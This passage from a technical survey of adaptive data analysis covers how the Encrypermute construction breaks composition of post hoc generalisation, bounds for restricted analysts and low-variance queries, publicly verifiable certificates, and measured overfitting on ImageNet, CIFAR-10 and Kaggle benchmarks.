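| Lyu and Talwar | Population accuracy within α, few rounds | √k/α |

A similar difference appears when the set X of possible records is small and the number of queries is very large. Lyu and Talwar prove that a mechanism with both sample accuracy and population accuracy needs at least on the order of √(log |X|) · log k/α³ records, up to a factor of log(1/α). This nearly matches the number that private multiplicative weights uses. For population accuracy alone, they prove a lower bound of only √(log |X|) · log k/α², and they left open whether the exponent of α could be raised to 3. Gribelyuk and colleagues answered this question too, by combining their mechanism with private multiplicative weights. The combination needs about √(log |X|)/α² records, up to powers of log k and log(1/α), so 2 is the correct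 exponent for population accuracy alone.

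## Safe releases that together reveal the whole sample

The limits on sample size apply to a single mechanism that handles every query, but a shared dataset usually has many releases, which different groups produce with different programs. Cummings and colleagues warned in 2016 that releases that each satisfy post hoc generalisation may not satisfy it in combination, even with a somewhat larger α and β. In 2018, Nissim and colleagues proved that the combined guarantee can fail completely, by constructing releases that each have an almost optimal guarantee but together disclose every record in the sample.

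### A mask made from the order of the records

The construction uses a procedure called Encrypermute, which encrypts some records with a key taken from the order of others. For example, if the possible records are the numbers from 0 to 23, a sample of five might contain 7, 2, 11, 5 and 9, in that order. The first four numbers have 24 possible orders, which are numbered from 0 to 23 in dictionary order, beginning with 2, 5, 7, 11. The order 7, 2, 11, 5 is number 13. Encrypermute adds this number to the fifth record, subtracts 24 if the total is 24 or more, and publishes the result, which here is 9 + 13 = 22.

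Someone who sees only the 22 learns nothing about which five numbers are in the sample. The fifth record could equally be 9 with order number 13, 2 with order number 20, or 11 with order number 11. For any five different numbers, exactly five of the 120 ways to arrange them lead to a release of 22.

If another release prints the first four records, 7, 2, 11 and 5, a reader with both releases can work out that the order number is 13 and subtract it from 22 to get the fifth record, 9.

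In general, Encrypermute computes the order number r of the first k records, which lies between 0 and k! − 1. It encodes the next t records as a single number m in the same range and publishes

c = m + r, reduced modulo k!.

Let D be the unordered dataset, meaning the records without their positions. Because the records are independent draws from one population, every arrangement of D is equally likely. Once D and the records in positions k + 1 to k + t are fixed, m is determined, but the first k records are still equally likely to be in any order, so r is uniform over its k! possible values. Adding a fixed number modulo k! keeps it uniform, so the release c has the same distribution for every D and is therefore independent of D. This argument requires all the records to be different, so if any record occurs twice, Encrypermute publishes a random number from the same range instead.

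Reordering the records in a sample does not change the average of a statistical query, so q(S) depends only on D. An analyst who sees only c therefore chooses q independently of q(S), and Hoeffding's inequality applies as it does to a query fixed in advance.

### From a few records to all of them

The order of k records can mask data with m possible values only if m is smaller than k!. Nissim and colleagues let the population be uniform over n⁵ types of record, which is 10²⁵ types when n is 100,000. There are about 1.55 × 10²⁵ ways to order 25 records, just enough to mask one further record. The order of 100 records can mask six, and the order of 10,000 can mask 1,426.

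The releases build on one another as follows:

1. The first release prints the first 100 records.
2. The next applies Encrypermute with k = 100. A reader who has both now knows 106 records.
3. The next applies Encrypermute with k = 106, which reveals six more.
4. Further releases continue in the same way, each using all the records exposed so far as its key.

Each masked release on its own has an α of 0.0043 for β = 0.05, but after 67 of them the reader knows all 100,000 records. The printed records have an α of 0.077, because the unprinted records act as a fresh test set.

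The final query equals 1 on every record in the sample and 0 on all other types, so its sample average is 1, while its population value is at most 10⁻²⁰. None of the mechanisms uses another's output, and the operators can choose them all before the sample arrives, so this failure does not depend on adaptive choices.

The theorem covers every sample size n and every number θ between 0 and 1. It provides a collection of O(log n / θ) mechanisms, each of which satisfies post hoc generalisation for every β with

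α of order √( ln(n/β) / n^(1−θ) ).

For a small θ, this is close to the unavoidable error of order √(ln(1/β)/n). Yet with probability at least 1 − 1/(2n³), a reader with all the outputs can find a query with a gap of at least 1 − 1/n⁴. The remaining probability covers samples in which a record occurs twice. The first mechanism outputs n^θ records, and each later one increases the number of exposed records by a fixed fraction, so that number grows exponentially with the number of releases.

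Two releases can cause a smaller failure without printing any records. The order number r is independent of D, so a mechanism can safely publish it alone. With 100,000 records, the order of the first 84,800 or so can mask the remaining 15,200. One release contains the order number and the other contains the masked records. Neither release alone contains any information about D, but together they expose 15 per cent of the sample and allow a query with a gap of 0.15.

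### Two releases and a pseudorandom generator

With the help of cryptography, two releases can expose the whole sample. The first again prints k = n^θ records. The second stretches the key with a pseudorandom generator, so that a short key can mask everything else:

1. It computes the order number of the first k records and keeps some of its last binary digits as a seed.
2. The generator stretches the seed to as many bits as the other n − k records contain.
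3. The mechanism flips each bit of those records where the stretched string has a 1, and publishes the result.

A reader who has the printed records can compute the seed, run the same generator and undo the mask. The seed uses only the lower half of the order number's binary digits. Because k! is not a power of 2, the digits are not all perfectly uniform, but those in the lower half are extremely close. For 100 printed records, that half has about 262 digits, roughly as many as the keys of standard ciphers.

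The second release satisfies only the weaker, computational version of post hoc generalisation, because someone with unlimited time could try every seed and keep the one that produces plausible records.

The proof shows that an efficient analyst who could overfit from this release would also break the generator. A test program receives a string that is either truly random or the generator's output. It draws two samples from P, masks one with the string and gives the result to the analyst, who returns a query. It then compares the query's averages on the two samples. If the string is truly random, the analyst learns nothing about the masked sample, and the averages rarely differ by much. If large differences were more common with the generator's strings, the program could tell the two kinds of string apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. Because the program has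 to draw samples from P, this version of the guarantee also covers only populations that an efficient program can sample from.

### Certificates that cannot be added up

Suppose the hospital's data office approves a release whenever it satisfies post hoc generalisation with α = 0.08 and β = 0.05. It would approve all 68 releases in the example, and the readers would end up with the complete dataset. Each release's guarantee holds only for a reader who has nothing else computed from the same records.

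The office could assess all releases together as the output of one mechanism, but it would have to know every release, including those by other holders of the data. It could instead require a stronger property that still holds when releases are combined. Smith gives this as a reason to use differential privacy, which lets designers build a large private mechanism from parts they have checked separately.

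The table compares the properties for k releases, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column shows where each release must have the property for the combined guarantee to hold.

| Property of each release | Property of k releases together | Where each release must have it |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc generalisation | No guarantee | – |
| Differential privacy with ε and δ | ε√k + kε² and kδ | On every sample |
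| At most R possible outputs | At most R^k possible outputs | On every sample |
| Output determined by m selected records | Output determined by km records | On every sample |
| Typical stability with ε and failure probability ζ | ε√k + kε² and √(kζ/ε) | On most samples from the original distribution |
| Local statistical stability with λ and η | kλ and kη | For every distribution of samples that earlier releases can leave |

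Differential privacy combines well because it compares probabilities for each pair of neighbouring samples separately. Earlier releases can change which samples are likely, but the comparison doesn't depend on that. Bassily and colleagues use the standard composition theorem for adaptively chosen steps. In its usual form, the total ε is at most

ε · √( 2k · ln(1/δ′) ) + kε · (e^ε − 1),

and δ′ is added to the total δ. For 1,000 releases with ε = 0.01 each and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 1.8, whereas adding the separate values gives 10.

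Short releases are even easier to combine with others. Suppose a short release has R possible values and another release satisfies post hoc generalisation with α and β. If an analyst fixes a guess for the short release and reads the other, the probability of finding a query that overfits by more than α is at most β. By the union bound over all R guesses, the two releases together satisfy post hoc generalisation with α and Rβ. If β is one in a million, adding a ten-bit release raises the bound to about one in a thousand. Encrypermute's outputs are far too long for this argument.

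Xu and Raginsky show that mutual information also adds up across releases, with each release contributing the information it adds to the earlier ones. Mutual information with the ordered sample already shows the danger of Encrypermute in a single release. If the possible records are equally likely, the 22 in the small example carries ln 24, or about 3.2, nats of information about the ordered sample, but none about D. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) proves a similar composition result for maximal leakage, which measures how much an output can improve someone's best guess about anything computed from the sample.

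For local statistical stability, *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization* proves that λ can grow more slowly than in the table if each step shifts the distribution of a random record only slightly on average. This result depends on the requirement in the last column. Relative to the original population, the release of 22 causes no shift. But once the first four records are public, it identifies the fifth, which shifts almost a fifth of the probability onto the value 9. In the paper's simpler parity example, whether a series of coin flips contains an even number of heads gives no information about any single flip, but it determines the last flip for someone who knows all the others.

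### Corrected proofs for perfect generalisation

Perfect generalisation requires that a simulator can imitate the output without access to the sample. Encrypermute fails this test because it maps each sample without repeated records to one fixed number, which no simulator can match without knowing the order of the records. *Typical Stability* (Bassily and Freund, 2016) extended the idea to samples whose records may depend on one another. A mechanism is typically stable if its output has nearly the same distribution on almost all samples that are likely to occur.

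If the operators choose all the mechanisms in advance, the parameters add up. The adaptive case is harder because the first output may make the records dependent, while the guarantee for the second mechanism assumes a sample from the original distribution. Cummings and colleagues published a proof, withdrew it after Raef Bassily and Adam Smith pointed out an error, and referred to Bassily and Freund's theorem instead.

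That proof also had a flaw, which *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) identifies and corrects. Bassily and Freund treated the simulated outputs as independent of the sample, but they defined each simulator using the real earlier outputs, which depend on the sample. In the corrected proof, each simulator uses the simulated earlier outputs instead. The simulated first output z̃ is then independent of S, so the guarantee for the second mechanism applies to almost all pairs (S, z̃). Because the first mechanism's real output z is nearly indistinguishable from z̃, the guarantee also applies to almost all pairs (S, z). The rest of the proof is unchanged. Banihashem and colleagues also extend the bound to releases with different values of ε. When these values are small, the total is of order √(ε₁² + … + ε_k²), up to a logarithmic factor.

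The failure probability rises steeply under this theorem. If each of 100 releases has ε = 0.01 and ζ = 10⁻¹², the combined ε can be about 2.3 and the combined ζ about 0.0008. Stable releases also require a lot of noise. To publish an average, Bassily and Freund add noise in proportion to the typical gap between a sample average and the population value. With 100,000 records and the same ε and ζ per release, the Laplace noise has a scale of 1.2, which makes an average between 0 and 1 useless. Differential privacy with ε = 0.01 needs a scale of only 0.001.

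Max-information, by contrast, does not combine in this way if its bounds hold only for independent records. Rogers and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the sample is n fair coin flips. The first mechanism publishes on the order of log n bits. Whatever those bits are, the second mechanism has low max-information on independent flips, yet the two outputs together reveal the entire sample with high probability. A p-value correction that relies on the separate bounds is then no longer valid, although no statistical query has a large gap, since each record has only two possible values. A differentially private mechanism with positive δ can safely come first in such a combination, but not always second.

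### An artificial construction

One could object that nobody would publish the sum of a record and an order number. An operator can also defeat Encrypermute by shuffling the records again before each release, because the order that masks the hidden records then differs from the order in which another release prints them. Banihashem and colleagues show that any replicable algorithm has a version that ignores the order of the records, with the same sample size and accuracy and at most twice the probability that two runs on independent samples disagree.

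The methods in common use are also safer than the theorem might suggest. Cummings and colleagues note that methods based on privacy, short outputs or compression each remain safe when combined adaptively with others of the same kind. The theorem rules out any proof that a combination is safe merely because each part satisfies post hoc generalisation. Shuffling blocks one construction but does not prove that such combinations are safe in general.

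Encrypermute works because both releases depend on the same secret. The order of the records can serve as that secret because it is random for every population and does not affect any average. In practice, a shared source of noise can cause a similar failure. Suppose two programs start from the same random seed, so that one publishes q(S) + Z and the other q′(S) + Z with the same noise Z. Each answer may be private on its own, but their difference is the exact difference between the two averages, whose decimals can encode the whole sample. The composition theorem for differential privacy does not cover this case because it assumes fresh noise for every release.

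## Guarantees when the analyst, the queries or the population are restricted

The limit of about n² adaptive queries assumes a hostile analyst, arbitrary queries and records with very many attributes. Few real studies meet all of these conditions. An operator who can rule one of them out may be able to answer far more queries from the same sample, but the guarantee then also depends on that condition being absent.

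### Few rounds of adaptivity

An analysis has r rounds if its k queries can be split into r batches, with the choice of each batch depending only on the answers to earlier batches. Queries fixed in advance form one round, and a fully adaptive analysis has k rounds. The majority-vote attack has only two rounds, however many features it uses, so two rounds are enough for exact averages to fail.

If the mechanism knows where each round begins, it can answer each one from a fresh part of the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all k answers are then within

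α = √( r · ln(2k/β) / 2n )

of their population values, except with probability β. For the attack with 1,000 features on 1,000 records, this comes to 0.10 with β = 0.05, whereas the gap on the undivided sample is 0.29. For 10,000 queries with α = 0.1, each round requires 645 records. Splitting by rounds therefore takes less data than Gaussian noise as long as there are no more than about 1,400 rounds.

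Counting the rounds in a long program by hand is difficult. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, automate the task with a tool called AdaptFun, which they first presented at a conference in 2024. It reads the code of an analysis without running it:

1. It draws a node for every line that assigns a variable, and marks the lines that send a query to the data.
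2. It connects two nodes if the value of one can affect the other, either directly or by deciding whether a line runs at all.
3. It limits the visits to each node to the number of times that line can run.
4. It searches for the walk that passes through the most query nodes within these limits. The number of query nodes on the walk is an upper bound on the number of rounds.

One example is a program that asks k queries in a loop, adds up the answers and uses the total in one last query. The loop query can run k times, but its result never feeds back into it, so a walk can visit it only once. AdaptFun therefore reports two rounds for the k + 1 queries.

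To choose a mechanism, Liu and colleagues compare √k with r · √(log k), where k is now the total number of queries. They split the data if √k is much larger, use Gaussian noise if it is much smaller, and use Thresholdout if the two are close. For the example with 1,001 queries, the values are 31.6 and 5.3, so they would split the data. The table shows the root-mean-square errors they measured on artificial data.

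| Program | Rounds | No protection | Splitting | Gaussian noise | Thresholdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round example, 11 queries | 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| Two-round example, 1,001 queries | 2 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 queries, each based on earlier answers | 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Logistic regression by gradient descent, 2,000 queries | 1,000 | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.014 | 0.210 |

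The rule picks the best mechanism in the last three rows. For the small example, it picks Thresholdout, which does worse than no protection. Liu and colleagues call the rule a rough heuristic because it leaves out the constants in the theorems.

AdaptFun's count of rounds is provably never too low, but it can be too high. If a loop alternates between two branches, AdaptFun assumes that both could run in every iteration, and in one example it reports about 2k rounds instead of k + 1. It analysed a program of 502 lines in just over a second, but took 85 minutes for one of 46 lines and did not finish on three programs with nested loops. A faster, less precise version handled those three.

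### Analysts with a fading memory

A program with thousands of dependent steps may still carry little information from one step to the next. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) describes the analyst's memory as a list of numbers h. After each answer a, the analyst updates h by a rule ψ and derives the next query from the updated h alone.

They call an analyst progressive if older information fades. For some number λ below 1, any two memories h and h′ must move closer together when they receive the same answer:

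‖ψ(h, a) − ψ(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ · ‖h − h′‖.

Suppose λ is 1/2, an answer changes the memory by at most its own size, and the analyst stores numbers to six decimals. An answer's influence then halves at every step and disappears after about 22 steps, so each query depends only on the last 22 answers. If the mechanism rounds its answers to two decimals, there are 101²² possible histories for each query, and a union bound can cover them all. About 6,300 records are then enough for 10,000 queries with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, whereas the Gaussian noise mechanism requires 920,000 against an arbitrary analyst. With λ = 0.99, the analyst effectively remembers about 1,800 answers, and the required sample grows to about 470,000 records.

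Conservative analysts, by contrast, give less and less weight to new answers, as in gradient descent with a shrinking step size. Once the steps are too small for an answer to change any stored digit, the remaining queries are fixed. If this happens after K steps, Gaussian noise needs a sample of order √(K · log k)/α², up to further logarithmic factors, instead of √k/α². With values stored to six decimals, K is about 130 if the step size falls by 10 per cent at each step. If the step size at step t is 1/t, also a common choice, K is a million, and the theorem does not help with shorter runs.

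Both results depend on the limited number of decimals. With unlimited precision, an analyst can move old answers into later and later digits of its memory without erasing them, and Zrnic and Hardt prove that such an analyst can overfit as badly as any other. Showing the analyst only the last few queries and answers doesn't help either, because each query can encode everything that came before.

### Analysts who do not know the population

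In the tracing attack, the analyst chooses the population and knows the secret key in every possible record. Someone who knew this much would have little reason to ask questions about the population. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, therefore divide the adversary into a sampler, which chooses the population and supplies the records, and an analyst, which asks the queries. The sampler passes no information to the analyst.

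The limit of about n² queries still holds after this change for mechanisms with realistic computing power. The attack uses identity-based encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to any numbered recipient with a single public master key, but only the holder of that recipient's secret key can read it.

1. The sampler puts three things in each type of record: its number, its own secret key and a copy of the master key.
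2. The analyst asks for the master key one bit at a time. Each bit is the same in every record, so its population value is 0 or 1, and any answer within 0.1 reveals it.
3. The analyst runs the fingerprinting attack and encrypts each query's value for type i to recipient i. The mechanism can read these values only for the types in its sample.

The analyst starts out knowing nothing about the population that the mechanism does not also know, and still forces an error.

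This attack relies on public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption than the pseudorandom generators behind the earlier attacks. Nissim and colleagues show that every efficient attack with the same structure needs public-key cryptography. In such an attack, the analyst and the sampler share no secret in advance, and the mechanism sees everything the analyst sends but can read each encrypted value only if it has the right record. Two parties could use such a scheme to agree on a secret key over a public channel. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can break any method of doing this, so no attack of this kind can defeat every mechanism with unlimited computing power. It remains open whether such a mechanism could answer many more than n² queries on a large domain. For efficient mechanisms, hiding the population from the analyst does not raise the worst-case limit.

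### Queries with low variance

The standard Gaussian mechanism adds the same noise whether a condition affects half of all patients or 1 in 100, although the sampling error is much smaller for the rare condition. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, adjust the noise to each query. Their mechanism computes the variance v of the query's values on the sample and adds Gaussian noise with variance

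max( v/t, k/n² ), where t = n · √( 2 · ln(2k) / k ).

With a million records and 10,000 queries, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.0024 for the common condition and 0.0005 for the rare one, and it never falls below 0.0001.

Let s be the standard deviation of a query's values in the population, and let

τ = √( √(2k · ln(2k)) / n ),

which is 0.021 in the example. Feldman and Steinke divide each answer's error by max(τs, τ²) and prove that the largest of the k ratios has an expected value of at most 4. This corresponds to an error of 0.042 for the common condition and 0.008 for the rare one. Their theorem does not control rare failures well. Markov's inequality shows only that all the ratios are below 40 with probability at least 0.9, which allows an error of 0.42 for the common condition. The theorem of Jung and colleagues guarantees 0.1 with probability 0.95 from slightly fewer records.

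The proof uses the effect of removing one record, averaged over all n records, instead of differential privacy. Blanc later applied this measure to votes from random records.

Shenfeld and Ligett proved in 2023 that Gaussian noise of a fixed size also benefits from low variance, and that the guarantee holds with high probability. For queries with values between 0 and 1 and a variance of at most s², a sample of order

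√k · max( 1/α, s²/α² )

is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The usual privacy argument gives √k/α². If s² and α are both 0.01, the new bound is 100 times smaller.

The proof starts from the covariance formula. A covariance is at most the product of two standard deviations, and the query's standard deviation is at most s. The other standard deviation is that of the factors by which the transcript has changed each record's probability. It is also small, because the answers to earlier low-variance queries can hardly distinguish one record from another, and it contributes a second factor of s.

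A version of the theorem covers measurements without a fixed range, such as blood pressure, provided that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. The usual privacy argument gives no guarantee here, since one extreme record could shift the average by any amount. This version requires the operator to know a limit on the variance in advance, while Feldman and Steinke's mechanism takes the variance from the sample.

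### Dependent records and concentrated queries

All these results assume that the records are independent. If they are not, even a query fixed in advance can get an inaccurate answer. For example, one source might deliver, with equal probability, a sample in which every value is 0 or one in which every value is 1/2. Another source might do the same with 1 in place of 0. Someone who receives a sample in which every value is 1/2 can't tell whether the expected average is 1/4 or 3/4.

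Bassily and Freund proposed excluding such cases by restricting the queries. A query is concentrated with width c and failure probability γ if its average on a fresh sample from the same source differs from the expected average by c or more with probability at most γ. If the analyst fixes such queries in advance, the plain sample averages are good answers.

The adaptive case is much harder. In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) study mechanisms that add independent noise from a fixed distribution to each sample average. Up to logarithmic factors, these mechanisms can answer the smaller of 1/γ and 1/c² queries, and no more. If the queries are as concentrated as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees for n independent records, the limit is about n queries instead of n².

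In the attack with c = 0.01, the population has 100 groups of record types. A sample contains one type from each group, repeated n/100 times, and a single hidden number determines which types these are. The analyst asks queries that are 0 outside the first group, so every sample average is either 0 or 0.01 and the queries are concentrated. But the repeated record shifts the average by 0.01, whereas a single independent record would shift it by 1/n. By keeping scores as in the tracing attack, the analyst can identify the hidden number after on the order of 1/c² = 10,000 queries, times a logarithmic factor. The analyst can then ask one more query whose average is 1 on the sample but whose expected average is near 0.

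Rapoport and colleagues prove that noise works up to this point by comparing the mechanism with an imaginary one that adds noise to the expected averages and so reveals nothing about the sample. If the sample averages are within c of the expected ones, the two mechanisms' answers differ by at most c before noise is added. After k queries, the mechanisms are still hard to tell apart if √k · c is small compared with the noise, which allows about 1/c² queries. A different type of mechanism might do better.

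### Small domains

Private multiplicative weights, which Hardt and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2010, models the population with one weight for every type of record:

1. All types start with equal weights.
2. For each query, the mechanism compares the weighted average with the sample average, using noise to protect the comparison.
3. If the two are close, it returns the weighted average.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the sample average with noise. It then raises the weights of types with high values if the weighted average was too low, and lowers them if it was too high.

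Each correction brings the model closer to the sample by at least a certain amount, so however many queries the analyst asks, there are at most on the order of log |X|/α² corrections, where X is the set of possible types. As with Thresholdout, agreement between the model and the sample reveals very little, and most of the privacy loss comes from the corrections. Replacing k in the formula √k/α² with the number of corrections gives √(log |X|)/α³, and the comparisons add a factor of log k.

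Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million types. For a billion queries with α = 0.1, the formula gives about 77,000 records, while √k/α² gives about 3.2 million, ignoring constants in both. The number of queries that n records can support grows exponentially with n/√(log |X|), so the method offers no advantage once the number of yes-or-no attributes reaches the order of n². The attack on mechanisms with unlimited computing power uses about the same number of key bits per record.

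Computing time is a problem much sooner. A million weights fit easily in a computer's memory, but 100 yes-or-no attributes would require about 10³⁰.

### Populations close to a known one

*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) avoids this problem when the population P resembles a distribution P₀ from which both the mechanism and the analyst can already draw records. P is κ-dense relative to P₀ if no record is more than 1/κ times as likely under P as under P₀.

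Suppose a laboratory draws the settings of an experiment from a known random process and records whether each trial succeeds. Let P₀ pair each setting with a fair coin flip. Any combination of setting and outcome is at most twice as likely in the experiment as under P₀, so κ is 1/2 however the outcome depends on the settings. Similarly, if an unknown rule selects 10 per cent of a known population, the selected group is 0.1-dense.

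Huh's mechanism starts with P₀ as its model. It corrects the model only when the model's answer and the sample average disagree, but it stores the corrections as a list of earlier queries with coefficients. To answer a new query, it draws records from P₀ and weights them according to this list, so it never needs a weight for every type. At most on the order of 1/(κα²) corrections can occur. A short record of these corrections determines all the queries, apart from random choices that do not depend on the sample. The description-length argument therefore applies and gives a sample size of order

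log(k/α) / (κα⁴) + log(1/β) / α².

The same argument shows that q(S) is close to q(P) for every query the analyst asks, so the mechanism has post hoc generalisation as well as population accuracy. The encrypted attacks don't contradict this result, because each type in those attacks has one valid key out of an enormous number, which makes the population extremely sparse compared with records that contain random keys.

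The drawback of the new bound is its factor of 1/α⁴. Ignoring constants, with κ = 1/2 and α = 0.1, the bound is smaller than √k/α² only above about 14 million queries.

### Assumptions an analyst can check

A small domain is the easiest condition to establish, because the operator can count the possible values in each column, or group them more coarsely before the analysis begins, without having to trust the analyst. The operator can also enforce a limit on the number of rounds by accepting queries only in complete batches. A count of rounds from AdaptFun is weaker evidence, because it covers only the dependencies within the program. If the programmer chose the variables after reading a paper based on the same data, the count omits that earlier round.

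Some algorithms can be proved to have a fading memory. Zrnic and Hardt give the example of value iteration, a planning method that shrinks differences between memories by a known discount factor at every step. For human analysts, they offer only an analogy with recency bias, the tendency to give recent evidence more weight. But a researcher who keeps a notebook can go back to the first result at any time.

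For a yes-or-no query with population value p, the variance is p(1 − p), so a reliable upper limit on the prevalence of a condition also limits the variance. Density is harder to check. In the laboratory example, it follows from the design of the experiment, but a hospital has no known distribution of diagnoses and test results to draw from. Concentration for dependent records is harder still to check, because it describes how averages vary between samples and the analyst usually has only one sample. The assumption then has to come from knowledge of how the data arose.

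### Certificates for a finished analysis

Someone who only wants to rely on the result of an analysis does not have to check any of these conditions. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, describe certificates that a learner publishes together with a result, such as a trained classifier. Anyone with a small sample from their own population can then check whether the result is valid there. If the algorithm makes no random choices, the certificate is the list of answers to its k queries, and checking it takes three steps:

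1. The checker runs the algorithm again, using the published answers in place of data. This reproduces all k queries.
2. The checker computes the averages of these queries on the new sample.
3. The checker accepts if every average is close enough to the published answer and the algorithm ends with the published result.

The learner's queries were chosen adaptively, but the certificate does not depend on the checker's sample, so the checker can treat them as fixed in advance. The checker therefore needs a number of records proportional to log k, while the learner needs a number that grows roughly as √k. For example, a learner that adds Gaussian noise needs about 3.7 million records to give 10,000 answers accurate to within 0.05, with β = 0.05. A checker with 10,300 records from the same population can accept the list if every answer is within 0.075 of the query's average on those records.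 With probability at least 0.95, it accepts a list whose answers are all accurate to within 0.05 and rejects one with any error above 0.1.

The checker has to trust that the algorithm produces a valid result whenever all the answers are within the tolerance, but doesn't have to trust the learner's honesty or data. A certificate can even come from a different population, because acceptance depends only on whether the answers are accurate for the checker's own population.

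Algorithms that make random choices require a further assumption. A dishonest learner could try many random strings and publish one that leads the algorithm to a bad result. Ngo and Kim prevent this by deriving the random choices from a cryptographic hash function, which their proof assumes behaves like a truly random function. The protection weakens exponentially with the number of stages in which the algorithm draws new random numbers, so the theorem covers only algorithms with a fixed number of such stages.

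Certificates save data but little computing time, because the checker repeats the learner's computation. Ngo and Kim also show that, for a broad class of such schemes, checking whether a rule is close to the best in a class of VC dimension d can take a number of queries exponential in √d.

The checker's sample must be new to the learner. If learners see the verdict and submit revised certificates, their later queries depend on that sample. Each verdict reveals only one bit, so a union bound over all possible verdicts limits how many more records the checker needs. In the example, judging 20 successive certificates requires about 21,400 records instead of 10,300.

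## Machine learning test sets reused for years

Public machine learning benchmarks reveal far more about their test data than the one bit that a verdict on a certificate reveals about the checker's sample. For more than a decade, researchers have tested image classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They get exact scores as often as they like and base new classifiers on the designs that scored best. If they had fixed 1,000 classifiers in advance, all the scores would be within about 1 percentage point of the true accuracies, with β = 0.05. For 1,000 adaptive submissions, the description-length bound allows errors of up to 33 points. Theory therefore guarantees little here, and only measurements can show how much overfitting has occurred.

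### Three causes of a lower score

Let q be the query that marks the records a classifier labels correctly. Let S be the old test set, drawn from P, and S′ a new one, drawn from P′. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop in the score as follows:

q(S) − q(S′) = [ q(S) − q(P) ] + [ q(P) − q(P′) ] + [ q(P′) − q(S′) ].

Adaptive reuse increases q(S) − q(P), which post hoc generalisation limits. A change in the population affects q(P) − q(P′). The remaining difference, q(P′) − q(S′), is ordinary sampling error because the classifier does not depend on the new test set.

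Test items in the training data also increase q(S) − q(P), even if nobody ever releases a score. A model that has memorised the answers will do well on the test set the first time it is evaluated. Post hoc generalisation does not cover such direct access to the records. The problem is hard to rule out for language models, whose training text may include published test questions.

Splitting one test set at random into two parts removes the change in population, and data collected after a model's training removes memorisation.

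### New test sets for two old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. They returned to the original image sources, repeated the labelling procedures and selected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then ran classifiers from a decade of research on the old and new images. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent.

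| Benchmark and classifier | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best classifier | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, a standard deep network (ResNet) | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best classifier | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, a standard deep network (VGG) | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

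Sampling error accounts for only about 1 point of these drops. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. If years of tuning had fitted classifiers to the old images, later improvements should have been smaller on the new images than on the old.

These slopes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a harder test set spreads out accuracies that were crowded together near 100 per cent. Recht and colleagues sketch a model that allows for this, in which every classifier has a skill, every image has a difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. If all images become harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every classifier, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. On this scale, the best CIFAR-10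 classifier and the one based on random features both lose 0.45. On ImageNet, the loss is 0.31 for AlexNet, 0.35 for VGG and 0.36 for the best classifier. A harder test set therefore explains nearly all of the drop, and adaptive reuse explains little of it.

An experiment on image selection supports this explanation. Paid workers had looked at grids of candidate photographs and picked those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues built their main new ImageNet test set from photographs that workers had picked as often as the original images. Average accuracy on this set was 12 points lower than on the old test set. When they instead used the images that workers picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old test set. Both new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

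The study cannot rule out overfitting that inflates every classifier's score by the same amount. Detecting that would require a second test set from exactly the same population.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions provide such a pair of test sets. The platform usually divides the test records at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

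They looked most closely at the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions. In 29 of them, the average difference between public and private accuracy was at most about 2 percentage points, and it was positive about as often as negative. The other five all had unusual data. One did not split its test set at random, one had recordings from only seven people, and three had only 90 to 209 records in the public or private part of the test set.

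Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test records, this group's public scores were about 1 point too high. On a two-class problem of the same size, a majority-vote attack with as many queries would inflate the public score by about 20 points. In a speech-recognition competition, the top submissions' public scores were about 1 point too low.

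A more sensitive test did find signs of adaptation. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of its errors would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the four largest competitions, improbably large differences were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. This pattern fits mild overfitting, but with hundreds of thousands of records even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and the calculation treats submissions as independent although many use the same software. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test records.

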